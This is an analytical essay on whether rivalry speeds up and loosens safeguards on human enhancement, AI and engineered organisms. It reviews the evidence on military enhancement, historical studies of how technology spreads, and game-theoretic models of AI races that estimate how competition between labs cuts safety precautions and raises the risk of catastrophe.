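# Competitive Incentives for Enhanced Soldiers, Synthetic Minds and Engineered Organisms

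## The claim that competition drives these technologies

Governments, companies and private individuals sometimes push a technology forward because they fear that a rival will have it first. Writers on security often make this claim about methods of raising the abilities of healthy people, artificial systems that do the work of a mind, and living things with redesigned genes or bodies. If they are right, people in these fields work faster and less carefully than they would choose to without rivals.

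The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB), which advises the US Congress, made a blunt version of this claim in April 2025. In *Charting the Future of Biotechnology* (2025), it warned that drone warfare would seem quaint beside "genetically enhanced PLA super-soldiers" (the PLA, or People's Liberation Army, is China's military), and that the United States "will never catch up" if China makes the decisive breakthrough first.

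Researchers and journalists dispute the evidence for such soldiers. The commissioners wrote their sentence as a conditional and cited no source for it. John Ratcliffe, then US Director of National Intelligence, had made a more definite charge in 2020, writing that China had run human tests on its own troops in the hope of enhancing them biologically. China called his article a "miscellany of lies". Elsa Kania, an American specialist on the Chinese military, told the BBC for *The myth and reality of the super soldier* that there was a gap between what the PLA discussed and what the technology could do. A 2019 paper she co-wrote on the PLA's interest in gene editing relied mainly on comments by Chinese strategists. Snopes' *Is China Genetically Engineering 'Super Soldiers'?* offers no evidence for Ratcliffe's claim. There is decent public evidence that Chinese officers are interested in enhancement,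 but very little that they have genetically enhanced anyone.

### Three families of technology

Human enhancement means using drugs, devices, implants or genetic changes to improve a healthy person's abilities rather than treat an illness. Two present-day examples are modafinil, a drug that keeps people awake, and the brain-computer interface, a device that connects the brain to a machine by reading signals from the brain or sending signals to it. *Augmentation Nation* (Davis, Dajee and Bhayana, 2025), a Harvard policy brief, lists both among the technologies with military uses.

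Specialists do not agree on where enhancement begins. Davis and colleagues use "optimisation" for improvement up to the limit of a person's biological potential and "enhancement" for anything beyond it. Favaro and Schwarz (2022), in *Human Augmentation and Nuclear Risk*, use "enhancement" for strengthening an existing ability and "augmentation" for adding a new one. Neither distinction is easy to apply. For example, it is unclear whether modafinil takes a pilot who has been awake for thirty hours past the human limit or only back towards a rested state. Asking whether the user is ill gives a clearer answer. A mind-controlled exoskeleton (a powered frame worn on the body) is a treatment if it lets a paralysed man walk and an enhancement if a healthy infantryman wears it.

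A synthetic mind is an artificial system that does the work of a mind, whether engineers train it on data or build it as a simulation of a brain. The term does not imply that the system is conscious. The present-day examples are frontier AI models, the most capable trained models of their time, such as those OpenAI has used in its chatbot ChatGPT.

An engineered organism is a living thing whose genes or body someone has deliberately redesigned. The commission gives the example of a soil microbe, already used on American farms, that draws nitrogen from the air so that farmers need less fertiliser. Some researchers go further and make hybrid organisms by joining living tissue to electronics, for instance by implanting electrodes in an insect so that an operator can steer it.

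In human enhancement, it matters a great deal whether a change can be undone. Modafinil wears off, but an implant may be harder to remove, and Favaro and Schwarz ask whether soldiers who leave the service will be able to reverse the changes the army made to them. Dengg (2025), in *ICARUS' WINGS*, a volume from Austria's National Defence Academy, classes brain-computer interfaces as irreversible, though he also expects milder versions that sit outside the skull, so one label covers both kinds.

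Heritable changes go further, because they pass to the person's children. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had altered the DNA of twin girls as embryos to protect them from HIV, and a Chinese court sent him to prison for it. According to the BBC, editing embryos is one of the more plausible ways to produce a genetically enhanced soldier, but competition by this route would be very slow. A child from an embryo edited in 2026 would turn eighteen in about 2045, so a government that edited embryos to match a rival would have to guess what that rival's army would be like two decades later. Davis and colleagues want the United States and its allies to agree to ban heritable edits.

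### The chain from advantage to weaker safeguards

The claim that competition drives these technologies is really six claims in a row:

1. The technology gives whoever has it an actual advantage.
2. Decision-makers perceive an advantage, which may be larger or smaller than the actual one.
3. They believe that a rival is pursuing it too.
4. They respond with money, orders or changes in the law.
5. Development goes faster than it would have gone without the rival.
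6. Someone loosens safeguards to keep up.

Any of these can fail while others hold. In 2014 President Obama announced, to laughter, that the US military was building "Iron Man", a protective suit called Talos. The perceived advantage was enough to start the programme, but the actual advantage never arrived. The military ended the programme five years later without the suit, though the makers hoped to find uses for some of the parts.

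The third link involves most of the guesswork, since one government rarely sees inside another's laboratories. In 2017 Vladimir Putin told a youth festival that people might soon create a soldier who fights without fear or pain, and that this could be worse than a nuclear bomb. Dengg takes the speech as a sign that Putin was toying with the idea of human enhancement. Davis and colleagues, who also note that Russia has its own enhancement programmes, think he may prefer global rules to hold back a race. A defence planner would budget quite differently depending on which reading they accepted.

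France seems to have responded to its rivals without giving up ethical limits, at least on paper. The defence minister, Florence Parly, said that "not everyone shares our scruples." The French armed forces received approval to develop enhanced soldiers, together with a report that set ethical limits on the research. It is unclear whether those limits would survive real pressure.

The clearest material on the sixth link comes from artificial intelligence. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) collects examples of American politicians citing the race with China to argue for lighter rules. Senator Ted Cruz, announcing a 2025 hearing called "Winning the AI Race", said that the way to beat China was to out-innovate it and "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". When President Trump took office that year, he rescinded his predecessor's executive order on AI, calling its safeguards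 onerous and a threat to American technological leadership. These examples establish that politicians give the race as their reason, but not whether it was the cause, because politicians who already dislike regulation would also have reason to mention a foreign rival.

The chain can also loop, with one side's response becoming the other side's evidence at the third link. Some analysts see China's work on enhancement as a direct response to American military research, the BBC reported. The same could happen in AI. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), even if China is not racing now, it may feel compelled to if the story of a race takes hold. A false belief in a race could then become true within a few years because people acted on it.

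### Four ideas about competition

Four terms from game theory, international relations and economics describe why sensible actors might behave like this.

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do worse if both defect than if neither does. Suppose two shops each earn £1,000 a week if both close on Sundays and £900 if both open, because of the extra wages. If only one opens, it earns £1,100 and the other earns £800. Each owner earns £100 more by opening, whatever the other does, so both open and each earns £100 a week less than if both had stayed closed.

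A security dilemma arises when the steps one state takes for its own safety make others feel less safe, so that they respond in kind, even if none of them is tempted to beat the others. Similarly, a driver who buys a heavy car to protect her family makes the road more dangerous for people in small cars, and her neighbours then buy heavy cars too. NATO presents its interest in enhancement as defensive, but a planner in Beijing cannot easily check whether it is. The idea also covers cases where "arms race" would be too strong, which is why *Taxonomy to Regulation* (2024) applies it to the contest between the United States and China over AI.

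A first-mover advantage is a gain from being first that later entrants find hard to match. Being first does not confer one if rivals can quickly copy the innovation. Much of the writing on enhancement assumes that an early lead will last. Dengg expects the global balance of power to shift in favour of pioneers in the field, and NSCEB says much the same about biotechnology in general. Yet in the commission's own historical parallel, military aviation, early leads did not last, as the United States flew first, fell behind before the First World War, and then caught up in time to benefit in the Second.

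A positional advantage comes from being ahead of others and disappears when everyone has it. A drug that keeps soldiers awake could give one army this kind of advantage, but if both armies used it, the advantage could disappear while the side effects remained. The nitrogen-fixing microbe is different because it still saves fertiliser when every farmer has it.

### Three signs of a race

For this claim, a race is a contest in which each side speeds up because of what it believes the other is doing. It has three observable signs. A side increases its effort because of news about its rival, for example by raising a budget. Development comes sooner than it otherwise would. Someone also loosens a safeguard to keep pace.

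All three signs are harder to establish than they look, because each involves a comparison with what would have happened anyway. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) describes how, once drones had proved decisive in Ukraine, militaries elsewhere moved money into autonomous systems and counter-drone defences. This may be the first sign, but a defence ministry that buys drones because it has watched them work is learning from someone else's war. It is racing only if it buys them, or buys them faster, because its neighbour is doing so.

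High spending alone is not a sign of competition, because a government may have reasons to spend that don't depend on what China or any other rival is doing. Dengg gives several. Western populations are ageing, so fewer citizens are fit to serve. Complex weapons take longer to learn, which makes each trained soldier expensive to lose, and societies have grown less willing to accept casualties. Extreme climates push people to their limits earlier in a mission. He also cites German research which found that more than 20% of soldiers sent to Afghanistan suffered from a mental illness, and asks whether enhancement could reduce such losses.

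Parallel growth is nearly as weak a signal. When a tool such as Crispr, which lets scientists make precise changes to DNA, makes gene editing easier for everyone, laboratories in many countries will expand at the same time, and this will look like rivals matching one another. Davis and colleagues write that other nations are "racing" to develop enhancement technologies and list each country's programmes, but the list doesn't show that competition caused them. Their statement that the PLA reportedly considers enhancement essential for overcoming technologically superior adversaries is more useful, because it gives rivalry as part of the reason. Favaro and Schwarz ask whether states are already scrambling to "out-enhance each other", and answer only that a race is perhaps inevitable if enhancement turns out to be what makes people and machines work well together. They also advise scepticism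 towards the hype.

### Military, economic and innovation motives

People also use the word "competition" for at least three different motives. A military motive is the wish to win or deter a war. An economic motive is the wish for sales, jobs or control of a supply chain. An innovation motive is the wish to solve a problem or find something out, and it does not require a competitor. During the Second World War, Vesta Stoudt, an ordnance worker with sons in the navy, saw that soldiers under fire would fumble with the paper tape on ammunition boxes. She wrote to President Roosevelt proposing a waterproof cloth tape, which led to duct tape. Although she wrote during a war, she was trying to solve a practical problem rather than outdo a German product.

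The motives for developing these technologies are mixed. NSCEB promises gains in defence, supply chains, agriculture, health care and computing together. The work often begins in medicine. Dengg sees a strong possibility that medical successes, once society has accepted them, will spread to the economy and the security forces. *Why the military should be interested in biomedical technology* (2025) identifies four groups of biomedical technology that are advancing in civilian sectors and have significant potential to raise military capabilities in the next five to ten years. An army that adopts them will gain an advantage from development it did little to drive.

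An agreement between armies to slow this research would not restrict hospitals and drug companies, and any army that broke it could still use their results. Patrick Lin, a philosopher at California Polytechnic State University, told the BBC that exoskeleton research, for example, first aimed to help patients. He saw no obvious way to stop others from turning such work into weapons "without overly broad regulation that also frustrates therapeutic research".

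## Whether competition forces states and firms to adopt what works

A government that dislikes a technology may still have to adopt it if rivals who use it grow richer or better armed. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who later worked on AI governance at DeepMind, built a general theory on this idea in *On Technological Determinism* (2015). Technological determinism is the view that technology follows its own path and societies adjust to it. Scholars mostly use the term to dismiss other people's claims, but Dafoe took the view seriously and proposed a mechanism that could make it partly true.

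### Dafoe's selection argument

The mechanism resembles natural selection. Groups differ in the tools they use and how they organise themselves around those tools. Some of these choices make a group richer or better at fighting. Stronger groups then conquer weaker ones, take their trade or frighten them into copying. Over time, the remaining groups come to use much the same technology, even if most of their members would have preferred something else. Dafoe calls this military-economic adaptationism.

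If one of ten farming towns on a plain takes up cavalry, the other nine can only breed horses, pay tribute or lose their land, even if they think horsemen barbaric. Whichever they choose, there will be cavalry all over the plain two centuries later.

An older argument for determinism does not rely on competitive pressure. Heilbroner (1967), in *Do Machines Make History?*, claimed that the technology of production advances in a fixed order, so that the steam mill had to come after the hand mill. He pointed out that several people often make the same discovery at about the same time, that technology rarely leaps, and that scientists can roughly predict it decades ahead. He explained the order by arguing that each stage needs the knowledge and skills of earlier ones. Hero of Alexandria built a steam engine in antiquity, but an engine that could drive a mill needed large iron cylinders, and even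 James Watt and Matthew Boulton struggled to make a piston fit one. This argument explains what a society can build at a given date but not why it must build it, and Heilbroner accepted that some societies have little interest in trying.

Dafoe's claim about competition depends mainly on the scale of analysis. Many historians and sociologists are constructivists, who explain a technology by the choices and interests of the people around it. Dafoe thinks they can be right about short periods and single organisations, while determinists are right about long periods and many societies. According to *Engines of power*, a later paper by Dafoe and another political scientist, Jeffrey Ding (Ding and Dafoe, 2023), the US Navy could have used radio as early as 1899 but took another fifteen years to adopt it fully because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority on board. The officers'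 pride would be central to a history of those fifteen years, but over the whole century the major navies all adopted radio.

His argument is therefore of little use to a minister planning for the next ten years, because it could be correct about the year 2300 even if it is wrong about whether anyone needs to hurry now.

### What the argument requires

Competition forces states and firms to adopt an effective technology only if the competition is strong, the technology gives a large advantage, and rivals can see that it works and can afford to copy it.

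Firms face strong competition more often than states do. A shop that loses money for long enough closes, and its rivals take its customers. States now rarely disappear, because conquest has become uncommon since 1945, and no one is likely to try to conquer a country with a large nuclear arsenal. A powerful state that falls behind usually loses growth or influence instead, and it copies its rivals because it fears what might happen if it doesn't.

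The size of the advantage is hard to establish because adoption does not prove that a technology works. *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* lists reasons why people who buy equipment for the American military expect too much of it. Planners underestimate how long projects will take and notice the evidence that suits them. The services compete with one another, and programme managers exaggerate to win funds. A war would expose some of these mistakes, but in a long peace an army can keep buying something useless. Historians can also misjudge technology. Walton (2019) warns in *Technological determinism(s) and the study of war* that they can slip into determinist explanations without noticing.

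The argument that competition forces adoption can also become circular. If a technology spreads, one can say that its advantage forced people to adopt it, and if it doesn't, one can say that the advantage was too small. To test the argument, researchers need to measure the advantage separately from adoption.

Small wars help states see which weapons work. AI-enabled weapons are now proving themselves in combat, not just on test ranges, which shortens every rival's planning, according to *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*. But a visible success can mislead. If leaders decide that large numbers of cheap drones win wars, they will try to out-produce one another. The paper cites a more cautious 2026 assessment by RAND, an American research institute, that large numbers of weapons may become better value but sophisticated ones will still have a role.

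The resources needed to copy a technology affect how selection happens. When copying takes a lot of resources, weaker groups lose because they can't imitate, and the survivors still end up alike. When it takes very few, everyone adopts the technology quickly.

### Ten thousand years of weapons

The broadest test of these ideas covers the period before industrialisation. In *Rise of the war machines*, Turchin, Hoyer and colleagues (2021) traced military technology over almost 10,000 years using Seshat, a databank of historical and archaeological information. They took 35 areas around the world, each about 100 kilometres across, and identified who held each one at the turn of every century. This gave them 373 polities, meaning independent political units of any size from a village to an empire. They recorded which of 46 military technologies each polity had, then combined the results into one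 score covering metals, projectiles, hand weapons, armour, animals and fortifications.

They then asked which conditions in one century predicted a higher score in the next. One candidate came from a model of technological growth by Rein Taagepera and Michael Kremer:

dT/dt = kNT

Here T is the level of technology, N is the world's population and k is a constant. The left-hand side is the speed at which technology grows, which doubles if either N or T doubles. This happens without any competition in the model, because a larger population has more potential inventors and a higher level of technology gives them more to build on.

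The researchers measured contact between regions by each area's distance from the nearest point on the Silk Routes, which linked the two ends of Eurasia. They also tracked iron-working and cavalry, which could push neighbours to respond. Horse archers with iron-tipped arrows, for instance, gave farming states a reason to build better armour and walls. Finally, the researchers measured features of the polities, such as population, territory, government and the use of money.

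World population, closeness to the Silk Routes and the spread of iron and cavalry all predicted higher scores. The size and sophistication of the individual polity had no detectable effect, although the researchers had expected larger and better-organised states to have more resources for weapons. Of the three predictors, iron and cavalry together had the largest effect, with a standardised coefficient (a measure that puts different variables on one scale) of 0.047, compared with 0.039 for world population and 0.027 for the Silk Routes. All three are far smaller than the 1.04 for the area's own score a century earlier, since societies mostly keep the weapons they have. Farm productivity had an even smaller effect, which did not hold up in all the checks.

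The areas also came to share military technologies. Between 3000 and 2500 BCE, some areas had at least ten in common with another area for the first time, and more areas reached that level in later centuries. The societies of the Arabian Peninsula were fairly small in the early first millennium CE, yet around 300 CE they adopted much of the equipment found elsewhere in Eurasia, as trade connected them to the Persian and Roman empires.

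This is roughly what Dafoe's argument predicts. Over centuries, a society's weapons depended less on its own characteristics than on its connections to other societies. It is much less clear that competition was the reason. The Silk Routes carried goods and ideas as well as armies, and Turchin and colleagues left measuring competition directly to future work. Nor did they separate invention from adoption, or regions that copied a weapon from regions where conquerors brought it. Distance between areas did not predict scores, which fits poorly with the idea that neighbours copy one another out of fear. A shared or related language did predict them. The researchers think this is more likely because similar cultures borrow from each other more easily than because they fight more, since earlier work found the fiercest competition between dissimilar cultures.

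The statistical fit is also weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers' best model accounts for 96% of the variation in scores, or 72% without the terms for past scores, related cultures and the like. But world population, military technology, and the use of iron and cavalry all grew over these millennia, so they would correlate fairly well whatever the cause. The researchers call their causal interpretation provisional.

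The study therefore supports the claim that paths narrow over the long run, but only weakly supports the claim that fear of rivals narrows them. It also has no information on what people in these societies wanted, so it can't show that they adopted weapons against their wishes.

### Why being first may matter less than adopting widely

Iron and cavalry changed the battlefield directly. Ding and Dafoe use electricity to argue that success with the most important technologies takes a different form, because these general-purpose technologies strengthen armies slowly, through many small applications and better factories. General-purpose technologies keep improving, have uses almost everywhere and need changes in other technologies before they deliver their full benefits. Steam power, electricity and computers are the usual examples.

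Electricity gave armies and navies searchlights, telephones, radio and electrical control of guns, not the destructive rays that were forecast in 1896 to revolutionise warfare. Even the leading armed forces did not adopt some key applications widely until just before the First World War. American factories took about four decades after the main inventions to electrify in earnest.

Russia's experience shows that early success with a technology may not be enough without a strong domestic industry. Its forces pioneered jamming enemy radio in combat in 1904, and its army paid for electrical research, trained scientists and subsidised manufacturers. But Russia had no leading electrical companies of its own and imported essential parts, which the First World War cut off. At Tannenberg in 1914, where one of the two main Russian armies had only 25 telephones, the Germans had access to Russian marching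 orders and took 100,000 prisoners. Britain could draw on a much larger civilian electrical industry, and its wireless communications worked well.

Russia was poorer than Britain overall, so to show that electricity was the problem, Ding and Dafoe compared the two countries' submarines, a narrower technology from the same period. Russia had 18 diesel-electric boats before the war. One class of them sank eight merchant ships in the Baltic in 1916–17, while British submarines sank 15 there over the whole war. Sinkings are a rough measure because they also depend on the available targets, but Russia kept much closer to Britain in submarines than in communications. Ding and Dafoe acknowledge that electricity is a single case.

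Ding (2023) applies similar reasoning to whole economies. *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*, his testimony to US senators, distinguishes a country's capacity to make breakthroughs from its capacity to spread them. He sorted the indicators in the 2020 Global Innovation Index into these two groups. China's average rank was 13.8 for innovation, close to America's 11.9, but 47.2 for spreading new technology, against America's 26.9. The sorting is his own and the data are old, but the gap is large. He thinks observers overestimated the Soviet Union for the same reason, because they looked at its inventions and neglected how few reached ordinary production.

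Japan may be another example. Wellisz (2024), in *Tomorrow's Electricity*, a review of Ding's book, recalls that Americans in the 1980s feared Japan would overtake the United States through its lead in consumer electronics and semiconductors. Ding and Dafoe calculate that the United States had nearly twice as many computers per person as Japan between 2000 and 2005. Ding said on a podcast from ECIPE (2025), a trade policy think tank, that he had studied this case and the two industrial revolutions for lessons about AI, and found that they contradicted the usual story that centres on innovation.

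Ding acknowledges limits to his argument. The country that invents something often has a head start in spreading it, because much of the know-how is hard to write down. He also told the senators that his analysis applies mainly to economic growth, and that a focus on breakthroughs may be right for military power, prestige and control over supply chains. His argument therefore offers limited reassurance to a state worried about a surprise weapon.

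If Ding is right about growth, Dafoe's argument still holds, because countries that ignore a powerful technology fall behind their competitors. But engineers, technical colleges and links between universities and business help a country compete more than arriving first does. A country with these strengths can be somewhat cautious at the frontier. Ding drew this conclusion for AI, telling the senators that American regulation would not allow China to race ahead.

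### Whether AI will spread like electricity

How military technology spreads matters most for AI, and the disagreement starts with how easily armies can copy it. In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), Michael Horowitz also compared AI to electricity and the combustion engine. He thought that if commercial companies drove its development, military uses might spread quickly and narrow the gap between the United States and other countries, although the cost of computing could hold poorer countries back. Ding and Dafoe reply that armies could not electrify just by buying dynamos. They expect armies with a strong civilian industry to keep or extend their lead.

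Horowitz and Ding may be right about different things. The United States has about ten times as much AI computing infrastructure as China and attracted $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024, against China's $9.3 billion. Yet *Mutually Assured Deregulation* argues that this has not given it a lasting lead in capabilities. That fits Horowitz's expectation and counts against Ding's 2023 claim that the American lead should endure. But we can't infer from it which country's factories, hospitals and army units will use the models better.

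The other dispute is about timing. Ding and Dafoe counted from the advances in deep learning in the early 2010s and suggested that, if AI spreads as slowly as electricity did, its full military effects might not arrive until around the 2050s. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), some people expect sufficiently capable systems to speed up their own adoption, which electricity could not do. Others expect regulation, legal liability and slow-moving organisations to delay adoption however capable the systems become.

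Early evidence is mixed. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) records that Americans have taken up general-purpose AI faster than they took up the personal computer or the internet. But reported use in the United States ranges from 18% in the information sector to 1.4% in construction and agriculture. In a 2025 trial by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, experienced programmers worked 19% more slowly with AI tools while believing they were 20% faster. Tools have improved a lot since then, so the trial is a poor guide to current gains, but it is better evidence that people can adopt a technology enthusiastically before it helps them.

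### Enhanced people, synthetic minds and engineered organisms

Dafoe's argument is weakest for human enhancement. Armies compete, but a general can count enemy drones far more easily than he can tell whether enemy soldiers have taken a pill, and the pill would be only one of many causes of a victory. Some enhancements are also easier to copy than others. Any large army can buy modafinil, so a lead based on it would be short, whereas matching a rival's edited embryos would take about two decades. Trials can measure whether a drug improves performance, but in peacetime an army could ignore a useful drug for decades, or issue a useless one, without suffering much for the mistake.

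Synthetic minds fit much better. Companies and states both compete hard over them, anyone can try a rival's public product, and armies have seen in Ukraine what drones can do. The shrinking American lead suggests that rivals can match a model with a fraction of the investment. AI probably also gives a large advantage, but if Ding is right, most of it comes from wide use. Competition might then force a company to adopt AI without forcing it to build the best model first. Selection has also had little time to work, since Turchin and colleagues measured change in steps of a hundred years and deep learning has been a major force for less than twenty.

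Competition is more likely to spread engineered organisms that work in farming than in warfare. A farmer who uses a nitrogen-fixing microbe can see the saving in the fertiliser bill, the neighbours can buy the same product, and those who don't may eventually find that their costs are too high. This is close to Dafoe's economic selection, although patents may slow copying among the companies that make the microbe. Military organisms are nearly impossible for outsiders to assess. An army that could steer insects usefully would have good reason to hide it. Its rivals could not copy a success they had not seen, though they might still spend money in case there was one.

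## How a race weakens caution: models and an experiment

Rivals who all feel forced to adopt a technology could still adopt it carefully. If every army tested a new drug for ten years before issuing it, none would fall behind by testing. Game theorists have worked out when this shared caution breaks down. Their models mostly assume that precautions take time, so a competitor who skips some gets the technology sooner.

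### Two teams and a known lead

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman set out an early model of this kind in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), which later work on AI races still cites. They modelled several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI, but thought the model would also apply to other races with a large reward for finishing first.

Each team has a capability, c, which it cannot change, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). Its score is:

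score = c − s

The team with the higher score wins and builds the AI. The winner's safety level is also the probability that the AI works as intended, so a team that wins with s = 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing a disaster. The loser builds nothing, so its safety level has no effect.

A successful AI is worth 1 to the team that built it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival. When e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

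Suppose there are two teams, both know both capabilities, and the leader is ahead by D. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake only by going below s − D. The follower therefore compares two expected payoffs:

- letting the leader win: s × (1 − e)
- overtaking: just under s − D

Overtaking is worthwhile only if s − D is greater than s × (1 − e), which simplifies to s > D/e. The leader can therefore set its safety at D/e, the highest level at which the follower gains nothing by overtaking. Going lower would add risk without benefiting the leader. If D/e is above 1, the leader takes every precaution.

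With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, a leader that took every precaution could be beaten by a follower with a safety level just under 0.8. Winning that way is worth nearly 0.8 to the follower, while letting the leader win is worth 0.5. The leader would therefore have to cut its own safety, and the follower would cut again, until the leader reached 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. To overtake then, the follower would have to drop below 0.2, which is worth no more than the 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 it gets by losing. The chance of disaster is 60%. With the same lead and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%.

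At an enmity of 0.5, racing cuts the leader's expected payoff from 1 to 0.4 and the follower's from 0.5 to 0.2, compared with both teams taking every precaution. Both would gain from an agreement to take precautions if they could trust each other to keep it. At an enmity of 1, only the leader would gain, because the follower gets nothing whether the leader succeeds or causes a disaster. The most hostile rivals therefore have the least reason to agree, even though their race is the most dangerous.

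The formula also supports two opposite policies. Armstrong and colleagues prefer to reduce enmity, e, by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging projects. But a government could equally conclude that it should widen its lead, D, since a larger lead allows more safety. Pulling ahead may, however, set off a security dilemma, which would raise e. If a government doubled its lead and its rival's hostility doubled too, its safety level would stay the same.

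Several of the model's assumptions may fail outside AI. It assumes that safety work only slows a team down, but an army that skips the trials of a new drug may also fail to notice that the drug doesn't work. It also assumes that the team with the higher score always wins, whereas a later model, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), gives the stronger side only better odds. Finally, it assumes that a disaster hurts both teams equally, which may be reasonable for an AI that escapes control but not for an implant that injures one side's soldiers.

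### What rivals know, and how many there are

Armstrong and colleagues also studied how the danger changes with what teams know. They drew each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. When μ is high, skill matters much more than cutting corners.

If no team knows any capability, including its own, cutting safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning is worth s × e more than losing to a successful rival. But the cut also adds a risk of ε in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which is one time in n if there are n teams. The gain and the cost balance at:

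s = μ/(en)

Again, safety cannot exceed 1. If each team knows only its own capability, x, the answer becomes s = x/(en − e + 1), so weak teams take the most risk. If everyone knows everything, the leader's safety is D/e, as before. Putting an enmity of 1 and a μ of 2 into their formulas gives these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 60% |
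| Its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

The risk is always lowest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own, because a team that might be far ahead or far behind gains little from a small cut in safety. Either of the other two cases can be the more dangerous. With two teams, an enmity of 0.5 and a μ of 0.5, the chance of disaster is 67% when every team knows all the capabilities and 78% when each team knows only its own.

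Adding teams to a race usually makes it more dangerous, but not always. When capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own, a race with more teams can be safer, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is unlikely to beat many others. With an enmity of 0.5 and a μ of 5, the chance of disaster falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five. Armstrong and colleagues still recommend encouraging teams to merge in nearly all situations.

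The result about information is the hardest to apply to real rivals. In 2013 the case of total ignorance could be defended on the grounds that research groups knew their own resources but not how hard it would be to build AI, but today rivals can try each other's public AI models. In the 2013 model, teams also choose only once, so none can reward a rival for holding back.

In models where firms watch each other over time, openness tends to help them stay cautious. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), by Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, two firms see each other's progress only after a delay, because each first uses its newest systems internally. These hidden capabilities make it harder for the firms to keep to a slower pace. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), firms facing a high risk of disaster relative to their profits want to stop if and only if their rivals stop. When they cannot see clearly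 whether a rival has stopped, they fall into a war of attrition, in which each carries on hoping the other will give up first.

At least when the risk is high, the firms in *Racing to Ruin* would stop if they knew that their rivals had, so they are not in a prisoner's dilemma. Reliable inspection might therefore be enough for them to stop, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma inspection only helps if someone also punishes cheating.

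### Racing in 18 months or 69

The teams in Armstrong's model give up safety, but the model doesn't include calendar time, so it cannot show how much sooner a race brings a technology. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (November 2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, tries to estimate the difference in months.

Gan's model covers the period between an AI that automates machine-learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three labs each choose what share of their computing power to spend on making their models more capable. Another 5% goes to safety research, and the rest goes to customers. A lab that moves more slowly gives its safety researchers more time to learn before each new level of capability, but it also spends longer running dangerous systems at every level. In the baseline the first effect is larger, so delay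 lowers the risk. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three.

A lab accepts another month of delay if the month reduces the hazard by more than some minimum, which Gan calls a hurdle. Under a common rule, meaning one research share that binds every lab, the hurdle is only the cost of being paid a month later, which he sets at 0.25%. Racing labs have a higher hurdle for two reasons. First, a lab that speeds up endangers the other two as much as itself, but ignores their losses. Second, arriving earlier improves its odds of winning a commercial prize, which Gan assumes to be half of the total value at stake. With N labs, a monthly discount rate r, a prize share π and a sensitivity κ of the odds to a head start, the hurdle is:

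Nr + κ(N − 1)π = 3 × 0.25% + 0.075 × 2 × 0.5 ≈ 8.3% a month

This is about 33 times the hurdle under the common rule, and almost all of it comes from the prize. With κ at 0.075, a lead of one year multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5. The labs therefore behave very differently in each case:

| Arrangement | Share of computing spent on capability | Length of period | Chance of catastrophe |
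|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three labs, no prize for speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The common rule nearly stops research, and progress continues mainly because the model assumes computing power doubles every six months. The fourth row is probably closer to what a government would try, and it leaves the chance of catastrophe near one half.

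How much of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule Gan attributes to each cause depends on which he removes first. Removing the prize first closes 91% of the gap. If he first makes each lab count all the danger that its own research adds, the risk falls to 33%, and removing the prize then closes the remaining 39% of the gap. The order matters because the two causes multiply each other. A lab that ignores two-thirds of the damage it might do has three times as much reason to chase any private gain. Averaged over both orders, the prize accounts for 65% of the gap.

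Gan took the 18 months, the 75% chance of catastrophe and the number of companies from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that writes forecasts and scenarios about AI. He assumed that racing labs use half their computing power for research and set κ to produce that share. He calculated the 69 months from these inputs, which he says describe a scenario and are not estimates. When he starts from a period of 36 months, the common rule takes 84 months.

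The conclusion about the prize also depends on how dangerous the technology is assumed to be. With a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed, the contest's average share of the gap falls to 44%, so the ignored danger to others becomes the larger cause. If that chance is below about 11.8%, or the period is shorter than about 13 months, no value of κ makes labs choose the 50% that Gan assumed. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with median risk estimates of 5 to 10%, but argues that the estimate for a rapid takeoff should be higher than a general one.

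In the same set-up, two racing labs would spend 11% of their computing power on research, three would spend 50%, and four would spend 95%, the most the model allows. This agrees with Armstrong and colleagues on the effect of adding competitors. If Gan instead assumes that every additional lab brings its own extra danger, each lab may slow down as more enter, but the total risk still rises in the cases he calculated.

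Restraint by one lab does little. If one of the three slows to the common-rule pace, the other two cut their research share only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the improvement that a common rule would bring. Labs would also offset part of the gain from better safety research by speeding up. If safety research became 25% more productive, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63% at the old speed, but the labs' faster pace would bring it back to 66%. The voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed in September 2026, would not slow labs in the model, because it provides for audits but sets no limit on speed.

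Gan concludes that if every lab published its capability findings immediately, as in his open-source case, they would all slow to the pace of the common rule. But in the older model by Armstrong and colleagues, teams that are level with each other and know it take no precautions at all. The results differ because Armstrong's teams can still get ahead by skipping precautions, while in Gan's open-source case a lab that speeds up speeds up its rivals too, so it gains no lead. Real publication is slower and less complete, and it also reaches foreign rivals, which Gan leaves out.

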